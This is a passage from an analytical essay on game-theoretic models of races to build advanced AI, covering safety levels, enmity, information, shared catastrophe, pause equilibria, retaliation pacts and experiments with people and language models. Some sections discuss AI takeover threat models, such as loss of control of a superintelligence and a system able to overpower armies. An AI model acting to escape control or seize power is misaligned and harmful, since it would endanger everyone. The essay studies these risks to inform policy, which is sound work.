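Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its system first, however small the margin, so premise 1 holds in its strictest form. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with *s* = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

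A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities are within a point of each other only 19% of the time, and cutting safety rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, they are always within a point, and a modest cut in safety can change the winner.

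Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then all in the same situation, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, consider one team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at *s*.

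The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. A wider range of capabilities makes it less likely that the leading rival was in the narrow band the team has just overtaken. Each extra win replaces a rival's system, worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team on average, with the team's own, worth *s*. The difference is *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ.

The team also loses something. It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and it now wins those races with a system that is more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium a small change brings no net benefit, so the gain equals the loss:

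*se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is larger than *en*, the teams choose complete safety, since *s* cannot exceed 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Enmity lowers safety because it makes winning more valuable. Additional teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness.

At *e* = 1 and µ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. But if µ is 2, two teams choose complete safety, and there is no risk. Although the winner still takes everything and the teams still find losing as bad as a disaster, skimping on safety would win them too few extra races to be worth the danger. Premise 2 is therefore false here, so the pessimistic argument fails.

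In the riskier case of two teams with µ = 1, both would prefer a pact to choose complete safety. Without one, each has only a 25% chance of winning safely, because it wins half the time and half of its wins end in disaster. Under the pact, each would still win half the time, but always safely. The pact is not an equilibrium, however, because either team could gain by lowering its safety to about 0.82. That team would win two thirds of the races, and its chance of winning safely would rise from 50% to 54%, while its rival's would fall to 33%. The rival would then do better to cut its own safety too. If both kept responding this way, their safety levels would approach 0.5, where neither gains from a further cut.

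This result does not depend on an extreme form of premise 4. Armstrong and colleagues restrict *e* to values between 0 and 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Teams only accept some extra risk of disaster to reduce their chance of losing. Since *e* and *n* appear together in the formula, halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology and merging projects.

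### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the level of enmity. With two teams at full enmity, that is half its capability. Weak teams take the most risk because they will probably lose whatever they do, so their carelessness rarely spoils a race they would have won safely.

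If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can be more careful the larger its lead over the second team, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to lower its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, again up to 1, because that is the highest level at which overtaking is not worthwhile.

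The table gives the chance of disaster at *e* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Five teams, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one safety level for all the positions it might be in, including strong ones where recklessness would throw away a likely win. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by being reckless, because it was unlikely to win anyway.

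When capability matters a great deal, the risks in the second and third columns differ widely. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. That becomes very unlikely as µ grows, and extra teams make it less likely still. If all capabilities are known, a close second is enough to make the race reckless, and extra teams make a close second more common. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% when teams know only their own capability (second column), but raises it from 10% to 22% when all capabilities are known (third column).

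However, full openness is sometimes safer than partial secrecy. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each team knows both capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a further exception by dropping the assumption that the top score always wins. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

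1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. It does the same job as *r* in the earlier contest success function, except that it acts on the difference between the scores instead of their ratio. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and almost always at *m* = 60. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, which is consistent with the pessimistic argument. The effect of openness also depends on how decisive the race is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publishing both states' capabilities makes the race more dangerous if decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer if it is below. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In a less decisive race, luck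 plays a larger part, so a small cut in safety adds little to a state's chance of winning even when the race is close, and the benefit of openness outweighs the harm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of race with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its intercontinental missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, because a government might have rushed either programme for other reasons.

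Competition among leading AI developers resembles the close race with public information in at least one respect, because anyone could see in mid-2026 that their best released models were nearly level. The developers know less about one another's unreleased models. Nobody has measured *m* for AI development, but public rankings may push developers to cut corners if *m* is high and may be somewhat beneficial if it is low.

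Another extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a more pessimistic result for AI. In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but real competitors, including the eventual losers, test dangerous systems along the way. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, equilibrium safety can fall by as much as half when neither state knows its capability. More of the danger each state faces then comes from its rival's choices, so it has less control over the total risk and less reason to take precautions.

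### When the cost of disaster cancels out

The teams in these models become more careful if a disaster is bad enough compared with losing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan's model has two states, a leader that deploys first and a follower. A failure is a shared hazard, a disaster that harms every actor, whoever causes it.

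Let *V* be the value of the prize, *S* the follower's share of it, π the probability that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each state and *I* the leader's investment. Then

leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state prefers to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when they are compared. A state therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever the value of *D*.

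Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0, and let π be 0.8, *I* be 10, *D* be 100 and *V* be 25. The leader expects to gain 20 from the prize, lose 20 to the risk of disaster and invest 10, for a total of −10. The follower expects −20. A rational state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it would lose more by following. If *D* rises to 1,000, the two payoffs become −190 and −200, and leading is still better by 10.

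Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5, above which leading beats following, to 37.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. With *D* at 1,000, the lower limit stays the same but the upper limit rises to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which states deploy against their own interests. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

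States deploy too early here because each ignores the harm a disaster would do to the other and fears being overtaken. In the first example, a planner who counted the harm to both states would wait until the prize reached 62.5. A state that counted only the harm to itself, but had no fear of being overtaken, would deploy at 37.5. The race lowers that threshold to 12.5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the effect of ignoring harm to others and the pressure of the contest itself, and adds impatience as another source of pressure.

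Tan's result depends on Premise 1. If the follower were guaranteed half the prize, leading would bring no advantage and no state would hurry to lead. In the example with *D* at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% is enough to delay deployment until the planner's threshold. Tan also considers making a state post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. To match the planner's threshold, the bond would have to be twice *D*, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin.

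The cancellation also depends on the two states' systems being equally dangerous. If a state believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first appears to reduce the risk by ten percentage points. With *D* at 100, that reduction is worth 10 to the state, which offsets the whole cost of the investment, so it will deploy for any prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The actors who most fear a disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they also trust themselves more than their rivals. By the same formula, a state that considers its rival more careful has a reason to let the rival go first, and that reason grows with *D*.

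### When a pause is the best reply

Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their May 2026 preprint. In their model, when a disaster would do enough harm, each of two states pauses its work on superintelligence even if its rival is racing. In both models, the states are rational, the prize is valuable and a disaster harms everyone.

The outcome depends on four variables. The capability gap Δ is the leading state's advantage over the laggard. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes all. *C* compares the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence with the benefit of a safe win, so *C* = 5 means the harm is five times as large as the benefit. Technological uncertainty σ measures how much luck affects the result, and a low σ makes the contest more decisive.

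Each state either races, with a safety level *s* of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. The first figure means a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A pause in this model is a temporary halt to make the system safe, and the state that pauses can still win. Its expected payoff, if its own safety level is *s*₁ and its rival's is *s*₂, is

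P(win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*]

Suppose the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. Based on the payoffs, a state should pause if its rival pauses and *C* is at least 1.6. It should pause even if its rival races when *C* is at least 8.9.

These thresholds produce three of the four outcomes that Roussel and colleagues describe, and a large enough gap in capability produces the fourth.

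| Outcome | What the states do | Where it arises at *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, whatever the other does | Equal states, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each does what it expects the other to do | Equal states, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Δ = 0.2, *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 |

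For equal states, Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma and Trust is a trust dilemma, like the two versions of the two-firm table. Subversion occurs only when one state has a comfortable lead. At Δ = 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance drops to 62%, but at *C* = 2 it still prefers to pause because it is likely to win and doesn't want to win with a dangerous system. The laggard considers racing worth the risk because it raises its chance from 12% to 38%, so Premise 4 is true of the laggard but not of the leader.

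The two models differ in their assumption about whether one state's restraint changes the chance of disaster. In Tan's model it does not, because if a state declines to deploy, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the winner's safety level, so a state that pauses reduces it. With equal states and σ at 0.1, a pause lowers the chance of disaster from about 12% to zero if the rival is also pausing, and from 15% to about 12% if the rival is racing. The harm from a disaster therefore affects the choice between pausing and racing, and it outweighs the prize if *C* is high enough.

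Tan's result reappears as a limiting case. As σ approaches zero, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races becomes certain to lose. Its pause no longer reduces the risk, and no value of *C* can justify pausing alone. But the threshold for pausing when the rival also pauses never rises above about 2.3, so the fear of disaster can still support mutual restraint even in a perfectly decisive contest.

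Tan acknowledges that his model applies once the race is under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice". He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable. In Tan's example, two states that both declined to deploy would each get 0, which is better than −10, but he compares only leading with following and so leaves that outcome out. He also assumes that systems become safer with more research time, yet he makes the comparison at a single moment, so neither state gains any safety by waiting.

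His model is therefore a good description of a state that is sure its rival will deploy tomorrow, but not of a developer deciding whether to begin a training run while its competitors make the same decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. In that model, the size of the hazard matters again, and racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low.

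Roussel and colleagues also make generous assumptions. In their model, a pause removes all risk and one of the states that paused still wins the prize later, whereas neither would win it under a permanent ban. If each state valued a ban no more than a safe defeat, the threshold for mutual restraint between equal states would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. The thresholds are lower if losing is less bad. At *W* = 0.7, equal states pause together if *C* is above 0.8, and a state pauses alone if *C* is above 5.9.

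The states' behaviour depends on the value of *C* that their leaders believe in. Roussel and colleagues argue that this value is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and the founding of government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a disaster against winning, which is what *C* represents in the model. A minister can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still believe that losing to a rival would be worse. Roussel and colleagues themselves think the scope for a moratorium currently appears limited.

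### Whether the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman try to settle the question without estimating the chance of disaster. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it will gain a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear power. They also believe that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both beliefs should also expect the race to be ruinous.

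A rival that foresees its own defeat has a strong reason to attack the leading state's project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The leading state could avoid this if its rival were unaware of the danger, but then there would be no race. It could try to work in secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. If the leading state's security is weak, the rival can also steal the research and keep up.

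If the leading state finishes anyway, it may lose control of the system, and a machine that can overpower every army would then be extremely dangerous to its owner. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one. A sudden jump also leaves researchers the least time to develop methods of control. Even a system that stays under control would give the few people who command it enormous power over their own country, so the United States might cease to be a democracy even if it won the race.

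These dangers lower the value of winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman argue makes the race a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will. They argue that states need less confidence as the dangers grow, and the model of Roussel and colleagues supports this. For equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state has to be about 79% sure that its rival will hold back when *C* = 2, but only about 20% sure when *C* = 5. How states could gain that confidence, through verification or repeated dealings, is a separate problem.

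The argument works well against someone who expects superintelligence to bring a sudden and total military advantage. Someone who expects a large but gradual advantage can reject much of it, but also has less reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) addresses more moderate advocates of racing by arguing that they may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If that is right, restraint affects what the rival chooses as well as who wins, which reduces the danger in a way that even Roussel and colleagues' model omits.

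A state may still prefer the risk of disaster to the risk of defeat. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. A Chinese superintelligence would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which a state concerned only with its own survival considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds the system, even though doing so might end humanity.

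Some people would choose differently. The physicist Arthur Compton said that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Premise 4 is believable for governments that think this way, at least while they expect the rival to go ahead.

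Katzke and Futerman reply that both states would still prefer a world in which neither builds the system, so neither needs to value humanity above its own security. In their example, holding back would also be the safer choice for the United States if an agreement reduced the chance that China goes ahead from 20% to below 10%. The weakness of this reply is that the 10% threshold comes from the American government's estimate of the risk of losing control of its own system. If officials put that risk at 2%, they would build the system unless they were more than 98% sure that China would not.

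## When mutual restraint can last

In most of the race models so far, each actor chooses once. Real developers release several AI systems a year, and they can watch one another and change their plans. An actor that breaks a pact may therefore suffer for it later, which gives it a reason to hold back that it would not have in a single contest.

### The threat of retaliation

Suppose the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma table face the same choice round after round. In each round, each firm gets 3 if both limit their systems and 1 if neither does. A firm that defects alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. Both firms follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger. They limit their systems until one of them defects, and after that neither ever limits its system again.

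Whether the rule keeps them honest depends on their patience, δ, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to a firm now. Patience covers ordinary impatience and also the chance that there will be no next round. A firm that keeps to the pact gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that breaks it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round. The pact holds if

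3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), and therefore δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma can restrain themselves indefinitely if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Defecting still gives a firm its best result in any single round, but it loses more in later rounds than it gains. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to defect forever gains nothing by limiting its own system. Repetition therefore turns the firms' situation into something like a trust dilemma.

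The pact is harder to sustain if a breach can stay hidden. A firm that cheats for *k* rounds before its rival notices collects 5 in each of those rounds, so the pact holds only if δᵏ ≥ 0.5. The firms then need a patience (δ) of at least about 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds and 0.89 if it takes six.

False alarms can also end a pact. If there is a 5% chance in each round that a firm wrongly believes its rival has cheated, a pact with permanent retaliation lasts only 20 rounds on average. With a shorter punishment, the firms can return to the pact after a false alarm. At a patience of 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter a breach, because the cheat gains 2 and then loses the equivalent of 3.42. After a single round the cheat would lose only 1.8, which is less than the gain.

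### A win that ends the contest

Retaliation requires a later round, and a decisive win may remove it. Suppose restraint still pays 3 a round, but a firm that breaks the pact now has a 50% chance of winning 100 outright and otherwise ends with nothing. The winner faces no later rounds, so its rival can't punish it. Breaking the pact is worth 50 on average, and restraint is better only if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 50, and therefore δ ≥ 0.94

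If a round is a year and there is a 10% chance each year that some third party ends the contest, patience cannot exceed 0.9. That is below the required 0.94, so the pact fails even between firms that care about the future as much as the present. A prize of 1,000 raises the required patience to 0.994. Danger lowers it. If the breach succeeds only one time in five, a patience of 0.85 is enough for a prize of 100.

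Premise 1 therefore threatens a pact in two ways. A steep contest increases what a firm gains by defecting, and if the win is also final, the other firms cannot punish the defector afterward. In the market for office software, by contrast, a firm that falls behind can still retaliate the next year by cutting its prices or dropping its own limits.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, rather than in separate rounds. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and determines how fast a firm's capability grows. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently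 end both firms' profits.

Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Two firms that advance together therefore both earn more, and they give up that extra profit if both hold back, even though neither falls behind.

In this model, firms restrain themselves by "pacing". Firms that are level at the threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is ahead, it waits, sometimes after a last sprint, while the follower advances at full speed, and once they are level they continue together. But if safety research is far behind, the firms race, because pausing would mean giving up years of growth while their existing systems remained dangerous. The longer firms have outrun safety research, the harder it is for them to begin a pact.

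The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of both firms' profits. This is the first cutoff, and the extra growth is worth the danger if the hazard is below it. The second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of the threshold while its rival races on. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. The last two columns give the cutoffs for α = 2 and β = 1.

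| Hazard | Which is an equilibrium | At *g* = 0.5 | At *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a trust dilemma. Both prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one worked example, a leader that lets its rival catch up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns slightly more, 0.3448, by racing from the start, so it races. If the rival would pace after catching up, the leader would slow down.

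Faster safety research helps restraint last. At a hazard of 0.3, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the firms from the first row of the table to the last, because pacing then slows their growth very little. This in effect counts against premise 2. But the result depends on the hazard jumping to its full size as soon as the firms cross the threshold.

If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress reduces both the gain from racing and the danger, because the racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly. The gain and the danger shrink at roughly the same rate, so racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises slowly enough. With the same α and β and the paper's discount rate of 3, this holds whenever each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard, however close safety progress comes to full speed. Better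 safety research makes a pact more attractive in that case, but the firms still have to trust each other.

The grim trigger works unusually well here because a rival responds instantly, which leaves a firm that cheats no time to benefit. As long as the hazard is low enough for a return to racing to be a believable threat, the firms can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing together is worth at least as much to each of them as racing together. In the two-firm table, the 3 from pacing together has to beat the 1 from racing together, and the 5 from racing alone no longer matters.

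Real firms can't respond instantly to a rival's progress, because much of it is internal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that cheats can build a lead in that time and keep it. Pacing is impossible at any lag if the hazard is below the first cutoff, and possible at every lag if it is above the second. Between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag. With a constant hazard and the values in the table's third column, the paper's formulas give a maximum of 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9, so firms in more danger can keep pacing with a much longer lag. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting progress before a model's release.

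The threat of retaliation can also sustain agreements that are less safe than pacing. In some conditions, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold, and the threat of a race deters each from developing out of turn. A lasting pact between profit-seeking firms may therefore restrain them less than outsiders would want. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted the harm to society as well as their own lost profits.

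Two of the model's assumptions favour restraint. First, both firms know where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a firm that wants to go faster can always claim that its system is safe. Second, no lead is ever final, because the follower keeps earning and can speed up at any time. The model gives good reason to think that pacing can survive in a market, but it leaves out the possibility that a firm could cheat, win decisively and so escape punishment.

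### How much of the incentive comes from the contest

A pact has to overcome the actors' incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides that incentive into impatience, disregard for the danger to others, and the contest for the prize.

The model has three developers. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time. A disaster at any developer destroys what all three have at stake.

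To accept one more month of delay, a developer needs the delay to reduce the total hazard by some minimum amount, which the paper calls a hurdle. If one rule sets the pace for all the developers and aims for the highest joint payoff, the hurdle is only their impatience, 0.25% a month. A developer that chooses for itself bears only one third of the hazard its speed adds, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75%. It also gives up some of its chance of winning the prize, which adds

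sensitivity of the contest × number of rivals × prize's share of the total value = 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%

The racing hurdle is therefore about 8.3% a month, of which impatience accounts for 0.25, disregard for others for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. The table gives the effect of removing each of the last two parts. (The 37 months come from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

| Situation | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
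|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No disregard for the danger to others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest before changing anything else closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the developers already count the full danger of their own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

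These figures are less informative about real developers than they look. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody measured the strength of the contest, which is calculated as whatever would make racing developers spend an assumed half of their computing power on research. If developers don't believe the risk is 75%, they may race hard without much pressure from a contest. Below a risk of about 12%, no strength of contest fits the paper's assumptions, apparently because impatience and disregard for others would already make developers spend more than half.

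The model is still useful for assessing premise 1. Its contest is far from winner-take-all, since a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize only 55% of the time. Yet this advantage accounts for most of the hurdle. If the contest is half as sensitive to arrival dates, the developers cut research to 8% of their computing power and the risk falls to 49%. If it is twice as sensitive, they go as fast as the model allows.

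If one developer alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three developers would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. However, the model is weak evidence about pacts that rely on retaliation, because its developers set their pace once and cannot respond to a breach.

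### How people play the race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a repeated race game, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other company, and in every round both companies chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The table gives the payoffs for each round, with the player's own payoff first.

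| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player is unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

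Consider first two players who each stick to one choice throughout. Over nine rounds, a pair that is always safe gets 50 + 9 = 59 each. A lone unsafe player wins outright and gets 121.6 if there is no setback. With a maximum risk of *p*, safety is therefore the best reply to safety if

59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), and therefore *p* ≥ 0.515

If both are always unsafe, each gets 68(1 − *p*), while a player who is safe against an unsafe rival gets only 5.4. Unsafe play is the best reply to unsafe play if

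68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, and therefore *p* ≤ 0.921

Between these two thresholds, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria, and the players face a trust dilemma. The 60% and 90% groups were both in this range.

People played no more safely at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would. From the second round on, 56% of choices were unsafe in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. A player's general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe play.

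Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a rival's safe choice, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This is consistent with many players following rules of retaliation, and it supports the idea that both safe and unsafe conduct can spread between rivals.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was associated with more unsafe play mainly after rounds in which both players had been safe, and that result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players whose own last choice was unsafe, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers did not plan any of these analyses in advance and caution against interpreting the results as cause and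 effect.

The two thresholds also depend on players sticking to one choice. If players can adapt, always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can make one unsafe move, stay safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. At that maximum risk, the only equilibrium among the four strategies Fernández Domingos and Han compared is to start safely and then copy the rival's last move. This strategy does well partly because only winners can suffer a setback in this game, so a player who stays half a step behind an aggressive rival avoids the risk. In a race with a shared hazard, the loser would suffer too.

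### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People had changed their behaviour much less in response to risk.

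The models also played more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly kept to two. A model could match the human average without playing like a person. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average, at 54%, but about half of its games fitted none of the common patterns.

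Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Telling a model to play as an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the least, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. Some models may therefore have played without being able to work out the payoffs. The experiment is a reason not to use language models to predict how companies would race, and it gives little reason to think that AI systems left to manage such a race would all restrain themselves in the same conditions.

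### Making restraint last

Verification addresses premise 3, that some rival will not accept the limit, but it works only on rivals that refuse because they doubt others will comply. In the earlier example of a firm with seven rivals, each 90% likely to keep to the limit, the chance that all seven would do so was 48%. If inspections raise the firm's confidence in each rival to 95%, that chance rises to 70%, and holding back becomes the better choice in the trust dilemma. Faster detection also allows a pact to last among less patient firms.

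Inspectors could visit data centres or work inside companies. They could also rely on hardware guarantees, which are features built into the chips. For example, a tamper-resistant component could record how much computation a chip has done, or block the chip from being used in a very large training run without a licence. But inspectors can check only the chips they know about, and a determined state could hide some or tamper with them. Many existing chips also lack such a component, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that a given capability requires.

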